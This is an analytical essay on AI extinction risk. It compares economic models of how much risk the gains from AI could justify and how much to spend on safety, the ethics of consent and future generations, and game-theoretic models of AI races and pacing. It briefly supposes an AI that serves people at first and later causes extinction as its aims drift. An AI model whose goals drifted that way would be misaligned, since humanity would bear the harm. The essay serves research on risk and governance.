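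| γ | Value of a year of life at consumption *c* | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, consumption *c* has to rise from 1 to e⁴, or about 55, before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Society would accept a one in three chance of extinction to reach that level. With γ at 2, consumption only has to rise to 11/7, or about 1.57, to meet the same condition.

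If the yearly risk δ is 2% instead, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so society should stop at once whatever the curvature of utility. In the log case, doubling δ cuts the best running time from 40 years to zero. Jones admits that his values for δ are "completely made up".

The model also assumes that the economy would not grow at all without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work by letting the economy grow 2% a year when the AI is off and spreading the risk over time. When utility is close to logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. When γ is 2, the same AI is no longer worth running at all, because it adds only eight percentage points of growth and puts a richer future at risk.

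### A single decision

Jones's second model needs no guess about the yearly risk. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and everyone faces the whole risk of extinction at that moment. The model gives a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile:

risk cutoff = 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with safe AI).

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth is either 10% or so fast that income becomes infinite immediately. In some cases AI also halves mortality, so people live to 200 on average.

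| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite income adds so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. A society that expected no growth without AI would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction in exchange for infinite income. With 2% annual growth, it would eventually get much of the same gain without AI, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite income would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most estimates of how people treat risk put γ above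 1.

The ceiling may be too low, however. Houlden relays an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that unlimited money would buy a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are more things worth buying. If AI led to entirely new goods, it could raise the ceiling. This is a fair objection to the figures for infinite income, though nobody knows how to estimate the effect.

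Longer lives matter more than higher income because they add years that are as good as the ones extinction would take away. The second model gives benefits less weight the later they come. After allowing for births, it discounts them by 1% a year, and mortality adds another 1%. At a combined 2%, an endless series of equally good years is worth as much as 50 years today. If AI halves mortality, the combined rate falls to 1.5% and the series is worth about 67 years. Society could then accept a 25% chance of extinction even if AI did nothing for income, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50.

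This makes the medical forecasts the most important input. With γ at 2, AI that brought 10% growth but left mortality unchanged would justify a 4.9% risk of extinction, and AI that also halved mortality would justify 29%. The higher figure depends on mortality never falling without AI and falling immediately with it. If ordinary medicine also halved mortality 25 years later, the cutoff from longer lives alone would drop from 25% to about 10%. It would also drop if AI's own cures took time to arrive, as they probably would, given the record of clinical trials.

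### Counting the future for more

If AI brings only income, a lower discount rate is a reason for caution because it gives the distant future more weight. When Jones cuts the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, with γ at 2, the cutoff for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the combined rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because society would be risking an endless future for a bounded gain.

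Halving mortality reverses the result and raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The combined rate is now 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future is worth about eleven times as much with AI. This ratio is so extreme mostly because 0.05% is close to zero. The model also keeps the birth rate the same when mortality falls, so the population grows faster forever, and additional people live many of the extra years of life.

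To check whether the result depends on that growth, Jones imagines a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. Someone who cares about the future can therefore still favour taking the risk if they believe AI is the only way to get the longer lives.

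### Why another model gives much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and recommend far more caution. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5, which gives a risk cutoff of 0.28%. Raising γ to 2 lowers the cutoff to about 0.001%. Either cutoff would rule out building transformative AI on almost any published estimate of the danger.

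Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Jones fixes it at six years of consumption to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence, which determines the value of life. The last column of the table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

| γ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth in their model | Their risk cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six |
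|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

If a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, a year of an average American's life would be worth about $17 million. People do not pay for safety at anything near that rate. One could still argue that humanity's survival should be valued far more highly than people value their own lives, but that would be a moral judgement, and Growiec and Prettner's choice of γ does not establish it.

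Their work does improve on Jones's in how it treats the timing of the danger. An AI system might serve people well at first and cause extinction decades later, because its aims drift or the side effects of rapid growth build up. In the main case, a planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the yearly danger kept rising with consumption and nobody acted to reduce it, the planner would never build the AI. The exact numbers depend on the same high value of life, but even without that assumption, a safe first year of superintelligence may not mean the danger has passed.

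Another of their results changes little when Jones's value of life is used. With log utility, people who expected growth of 30% a year would give up 87.5% of their consumption, every year for ever, to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. At Jones's value, they would give up 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because growth at that rate would return people to today's consumption in about seven years.

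### How much to spend on safety

If somebody is going to build AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

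The amount worth spending also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones shows that at the best level of spending

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% and values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on future generations, already calls for governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

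Optimal spending is much higher in Jones's full model, in the version of March 2025. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

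These percentages look too high given the model's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of a $56,000 income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten, the best level of spending would be zero in the baseline and about 8% of GDP a year with an initial risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. By the same reasoning, the 1.8% in the shorter calculation is a share of one year's income, or about 0.18% a year over a decade.

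Even 0.18% of American GDP is roughly $50 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely grown since, but spending would have had to grow a thousandfold to reach $50 billion. The shorter calculation also suggests why the first spending might be worthwhile even at a 1% risk. In that calculation, early money can achieve far more than later money, which is plausible in a field this small, whereas in the full model returns decline only gradually. Jones's broad conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety is therefore much better supported than his 15.8% figure.

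### What the models assume

The risk cutoffs have to be compared with estimates of the actual danger, which range widely. With γ at 2 and no medical gains, the 4.9% cutoff lies above the 0.4% that the best forecasters gave in 2022 and below the 8% on Metaculus. If AI halves mortality, even the 25% median from the summit on existential risk falls below the cutoff. But these estimates include the chance that very powerful AI never arrives, so they understate the risk in a world of 10% growth. Jones points out that the AI most likely to bring enormous gains is also most likely to be dangerous.

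Both of Jones's models treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or to have children, and Jones accepts that this view would lower the cutoffs. The value of life used in the models is also a problem because it comes from choices about small risks, such as whether to pay for a safer car. Someone who would accept $100 to face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death might refuse any sum to face a chance of one in three.

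The models also have a single planner who decides for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the actual decision, and that they may be unusually willing to gamble or feel that competition forces them to. A developer whose γ is close to 1 would launch at a 30% risk, while one whose γ is 2 would refuse at 5%. If either can launch alone, the first can expose both to a risk that the second would refuse.

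Safety spending raises a similar problem. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says Jones's case for significant investment seems "incontrovertible", but notes that Jones doesn't say who would pay. If each government spent money only to protect its own citizens, it would ignore most of the lives it could save. About 96% of the people who would benefit from US spending, for example, live in other countries.

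Finally, the cutoffs apply to a choice between building AI now and never building it, so a risk below the cutoff is a reason to prefer AI to no AI but doesn't show that AI should be launched today. Jones says that waiting may be better while the risk can still fall, and that his calculation applies once it can't fall any further. With γ at 2 and mortality halved, the cutoff is 29%, so a 20% risk would be acceptable. But if waiting ten years lowered the risk below about 17%, waiting would be better than building now.

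Houlden adds the option of waiting to Jones's first model, with AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause that cuts this risk by a relative 5% or 10% changes the value of the future by between −0.4% and +3.27%, depending on γ and the discount rate. Houlden first found that a longer pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, which had compared only pauses of nearby lengths instead of all possible lengths. In some cases, the correction changed the best choice from no pause to a pause.

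## Whose interests count: people alive now and future generations

How much risk the gains from AI could justify also depends on whose gains and losses count. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a version of this view with a case called Happy Eve. You can press a button that brings Eve into existence with a happy life, without making anyone else better or worse off. If you don't press it, nobody has a complaint, because Eve never exists, whereas a drowning stranger you fail to rescue does have a complaint.

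On an impersonal view, possible future people count too. *Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) supports this with a case in which everyone on Earth becomes sterile. People are unhappy about it but carry on with their lives until the last of them dies. If only existing people count, the only thing wrong with this outcome is their unhappiness. That seems to leave out most of what is bad about the end of humanity.

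In practice, the person-affecting view leaves out nearly everyone who is not yet born. A decision large enough to change the future also changes who has children together and when, so different people are born. A woman born in 2150 under one AI policy would not exist under another, so neither policy makes her better or worse off.

### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known impersonal argument, which is that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. The group of galaxies around ours contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support,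 while extinction would lose all of them. If people could live among the stars for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

The argument assumes that future lives would be good and that their value adds up without limit, with no discount for lives further in the future. It doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Even if humanity could last only another 100,000 years on Earth at its present size, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 1,000 years, provided the delay did not add other dangers.

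In the same essay, Bostrom explains why a person-affecting view leads to a different answer. Sudden extinction would cost each person alive about 40 years of life on average, which he considered a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If new technology might let some of those people live far longer, developing it quickly would matter a great deal, because anyone who died of old age before it arrived would miss out.

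### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence puts numbers on this second line of thought. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

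(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below 97%, since 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If AI also made lives better, the cutoff would be higher, because each year lived with AI would count for more.

| Years left if AI succeeds | Cutoff if life is as good as now | Cutoff if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% |
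| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. He does not claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. In the same discussion, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. In the paper, he leaves the impersonal view for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

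The model also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models therefore give each extra year less value the more years a person has, with a utility curvature γ of 0.26. This change alone would lower the 97% cutoff only to 93%.

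Discounting the future makes a much larger difference. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today and one of 1,400 is worth about 33, which lowers the cutoff to 44%. Bostrom told a critic that he chose 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", but the choice hardly matters at that rate, because even eternal life would raise the cutoff only to 45%.

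Who would get the extra years matters much more. One participant in the discussion suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the cutoff would be about 0.001%. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%, but nine people in ten would run that risk without getting any extra years. This inequality isn't visible in an average, and the slow spread of HIV drugs is a reason to take it seriously.

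Two further assumptions raise the cutoff. The simple model includes no medical progress without superintelligence, and several critics complained that even Bostrom's fuller models do not estimate how likely such progress is. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting much longer. Death is also the worst possible outcome in the simple model. Another participant thought that people who controlled a powerful AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse.

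### Surgery or Russian roulette

The person-affecting view also explains why Bostrom compares building AI to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. Whether the patient should have the operation depends on how much better his life would be afterwards, how he feels about risk, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

The comparison with surgery is fair if only existing people count, because everyone alive is in the patient's position and will die of ageing if nothing else kills them first. It is badly incomplete if future generations count too, because humanity as a whole can continue as new generations replace the old. Humanity faces other threats to its survival, but nobody has shown that it will die out within a few decades unless it builds superintelligence. On an impersonal view, humanity is therefore much closer to the healthy roulette player, although it has a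 great deal to win.

### What a count of life-years leaves out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children is a reason to launch later and concern for ageing parents is a reason to launch sooner, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. His only comment on the wish for humanity to survive was that it needed a separate analysis.

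Bostrom's balance between children and parents covers only people already alive, which is a large omission. Häggström points this out and says that he himself cares about future generations. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than agree to even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to tell them that their true interests lie in accepting a far higher risk.

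Participants in the debate disagree about how strongly people care about humanity's future. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to the latter. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, which seems right.

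Even modest concern for future generations changes the answer considerably. One participant reran a version of Bostrom's model in which the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. People who cared only about their own lifespan would launch after 8 months. If they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, they would wait 11 years. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Only those who died while waiting would lose out. In the model they make up about a quarter of the people alive today, though at the present death rate the share would be closer to 8%.

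### Killing most people to benefit a few

A harsher objection responded to a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Like Jones's models, his therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. In Bostrom's model, the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second scenario monstrous. The objector argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

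Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, whereas in the original gamble everyone shares the same fate. The difference in equality is real, but the point about killing is weaker, because a company that launched a system it thought 97% likely to kill everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to progress. The objection loses some force at lower risks, since societies accept projects that will kill a few people, such as building motorways, if the benefits are large and widely shared.

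### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Surgeons need their patients' consent, and Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He calls this a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anybody builds superintelligence.

When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still work out the risks and benefits to inform it. He expects the processes that settle the matter not to be especially legitimate, and wants to know how people might nudge them. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would do wrong even if the operation increased the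 patient's life expectancy.

A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. If most people voted to launch, the rest would face a risk they had refused, and if most voted to wait, people already dying would lose a possible cure. The forum's participants disagreed about whether that loss is a harm. One argued that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure for cancer harms nobody, but a factory whose fumes cause cancer harms people. Another answered that a government banning the research would be more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. That comparison works only if the operation endangers nobody but the patient, and people want to restrict AI because of the danger to everyone else.

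### The old, the sick and the poor

People would accept different levels of risk, even if they agreed on the facts and cared only about themselves. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Old and sick people are also less able to wait for a safer system. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain.

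Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income, since in his model a year of life is worth more years of consumption to richer people. With 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, AI is worth running only for people who value a year of life at less than five years of consumption. The average American values it at six and would refuse. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 and would accept. The poorer person accepts because higher consumption would improve her life more, not because her life matters less. This result assumes that her income would grow as fast as everyone else's.

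Many people think policy should give extra weight to benefits for those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this strengthens the case for speed, since the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch. The conclusion changes if about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. Young people would then be the worst off, because they have not yet had their 70 years and a failed launch could deprive them of those years. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks comes from confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom notes that a grandparent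 might prefer to wait.

### What people say they want

Surveys fit some of these predictions, though not necessarily for the reasons in the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A poll by the research firm Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) covered in June, also points to a growing gap between countries. Lower incomes might explain part of the optimism. But Stanford HAI also finds that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their governments to regulate AI, so they may simply expect less danger.

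Age shows a similar pattern in the United States. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes towards AI have worsened this year after improving for two years, and young adults have become especially sceptical. Someone with 60 years left to live has good reason to be cautious, but young people also seem to be thinking about work. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 60% of those under 30 are somewhat or very worried that AI will replace jobs they rely on. It also reports that 45% of them think broad economic benefits are likely, a higher share than among older people.

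The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* addresses consent more directly. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The question is worded in a way that makes agreement likely, and someone could agree and still welcome AI developed with safeguards. Still, the result is hard to read as consent to a race. A worldwide vote might turn out differently, because far more people live in Asia than in North America and Europe together. The majority Häggström asks for could therefore exist even if most people opposed the race in the countries that now build much of the most capable AI.

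## What a coordination failure is and how it raises the risk

The risk cutoffs in the economic models are for a single decision-maker choosing whether to go ahead. In reality, several companies and governments decide separately, and what each finds worthwhile depends on what it expects the others to do. The result can be a coordination failure, which leaves them all worse off even if they are all sensible and well informed. This failure can last because the bad outcome may be an equilibrium, in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice.

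### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and free riding

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back does little unless somebody can punish the party that breaks it. A stag hunt is easier to solve. Two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, so they fail only if they don't trust each other.

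Free riding means leaving others to pay for something that everyone can use. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $20 million to develop and be worth $5 million to each of ten companies. If they shared the cost, they would gain $30 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $15 million, so each waits for another to pay.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that such races are prisoner's dilemmas. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work.) It starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then revises them. The table shows what one country gets in each case.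 Only the order of the numbers matters. The last row is a standard stag hunt for comparison.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A mutual race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war to stop a rival from winning, and this lowers its value. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Racing while rivals hold back is also worth less than advocates think, because the leader may not gain lasting dominance. Rivals could steal its models, train their own on its models' answers or sabotage its data centres.

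Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In their revised table, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would still race. But if the value of racing alone fell only slightly further, the game would become a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the last row, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

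In a stag hunt, an agreement may need only verification, because a country that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, that country would still gain by racing, so the agreement also needs penalties large enough to remove the gain. Talk of an inevitable race does particular harm in a stag hunt, because a government convinced by it will race, giving its rival a good reason to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

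### What a company would risk and what the world would

Companies may take too much risk even without a rival. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the world and a catastrophe would cost it 1,000. A planner acting for everyone would go ahead at a risk *p* only if

(1 − *p*) × 100 > *p* × 1,000,

which gives a risk cutoff of 9%. A company that stands to win 60 and lose 60 would accept any risk up to 50%, because it gets 60% of the gain and bears only 6% of the loss. At a risk of 30%, launching is worth 24 to the company and −230 to the world.

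Making the company bear the whole loss would solve this problem if the company had no competitors. With 1,000 to lose, it would refuse any risk above 5.7%. But suppose a rival will launch at a 30% risk if the company doesn't. Launching is then worth −258 to the company and not launching is worth −300, since it faces the same danger either way but can win the prize only by launching. Launching is better by 42, however large the loss.

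Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this effect. Two developers compete for a prize *V*. Deploying the AI costs *I*, the system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both developers lose *D*. If the loser of the race gets nothing, each will deploy as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π. But deployment is worth more than nothing to the winner only if *V* exceeds

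(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If π is 90%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the developers deploy for any prize above 11, even though the winner expects a loss on any prize below 122. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait for a prize of 233, and one who also counted the rest of humanity's would wait for a much larger one. Doubling *D* raises the winner's break-even prize from 122 to 233 but leaves the deployment threshold at 11. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that decides not to strike first can expect to survive, so it has a stronger reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

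Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, winning is worth an extra 100 to it, a tenth of *D*. Both developers can believe this about each other, and the one that fears disaster more will then be more eager to deploy first.

Tan examines two remedies. A developer could post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the developer as careful as the planner. Nobody could post that much if *D* is the cost of human extinction, though a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the developers could agree in advance that the winner would share the prize. In the example above, the loser would need to receive about 48% of it.

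The model's bleakest result depends on assuming that waiting achieves nothing because the rival will deploy at once, at the same risk. That may be true in the last days of a race. Earlier on, a developer that waits may give safety research more time, and its rival may decide to wait too. The danger is then no longer the same whether the developer waits or deploys. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, but this is largely an assumption of the model, which treats the rival's acceleration as given.

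### When companies can pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the longer period in which companies can watch each other and change speed. Two companies each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle safely, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While neither company is above the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable company passes it, both face a hazard rate that grows with the gap between that company's capability and the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger until the threshold has caught up.

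Both firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α when it races and shrink at a rate β when its rival races. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both race than if neither does.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses a point at or above the safety threshold, stops there, and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the two firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*.

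Which strategies can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would harm the firms as much as the actual, rising rate does when they race from the threshold. The last column of the table gives the cutoffs for one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, in which safety advances at half the maximum speed. The model doesn't define its unit of time in years, so the figures here treat one unit as 30 years. On this scale, racing raises a firm's own profits by 6.7% a year and lowers its rival's by 3.3% a year, and the firms discount future profits by 10% a year.

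| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the numerical case |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 1.7% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 1.7% to 3.3% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 3.3% a year |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that firms get if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff is what a firm gains by speeding up when its rival's speed stays the same. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader does better by slowing down, at least for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

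The numerical case has an effective hazard of 3% a year, so both racing and pacing are possible. Suppose one firm has reached the safety threshold with a three-year lead. If it slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, the leader's future profits are worth 11.1 years of today's. If it races, they are worth 10.3 years. But if it slows down and the rival keeps racing, the leader loses its advantage over six years and has to start racing again, and its future profits are worth 10.2 years. It should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do so too, as in a stag hunt.

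This model gives more reason for hope than Tan's, because a more dangerous technology makes restraint more likely. The leader controls how far AI gets ahead of safety, so it can protect both firms by slowing down. But this hope applies only when the danger is large compared with profits. At a constant hazard of 1.5% a year, the two firms would race despite a 36% chance of disaster within 30 years. An agreement between them would not help, since both would earn more by racing. Only someone who also counted the losses to everyone else, such as a government, would have a reason to stop them. Restraint may also fail if AI is already far beyond the safety threshold, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

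### Faster safety research and hidden progress

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous because the gap between capability and safety widens more slowly. If the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, the second effect can be strong enough that racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research becomes, as long as it stays slower than the firms' top speed. In the numerical case, the hazard rises steeply enough that much faster safety research would remove the racing equilibrium, but racing would always remain an equilibrium if the hazard rose less than three-fifths as steeply. Sufficiently fast safety research would also end the race if the hazard were the same at any distance above the threshold.

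A safety technique that lowers the hazard at every gap can also make a race more likely, because firms have less to fear from racing. The world could still be safer overall, but if firms used the extra safety to go faster, it would gain less than it would from the technique alone. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed, so they can't show what would happen if firms moved staff between safety and capabilities work.

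Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies develop AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn too late that a company has stopped pacing. In this version of the model, each firm paces until it sees the other stop, then races forever, and the threat of that race sustains the agreement. The longer a breach stays hidden, the larger the lead the cheating firm can build, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

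How much delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. With the same profits and discount rate and a constant hazard of 3% a year, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 18 years. At 1.8%, just above the lower cutoff, they can sustain it with a delay of only about one year. Outside inspectors could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside companies, as METR's evaluators have done.

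### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Even purely self-interested governments may have reasons to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing does so safely. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser gets nothing if the winner takes all, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe.

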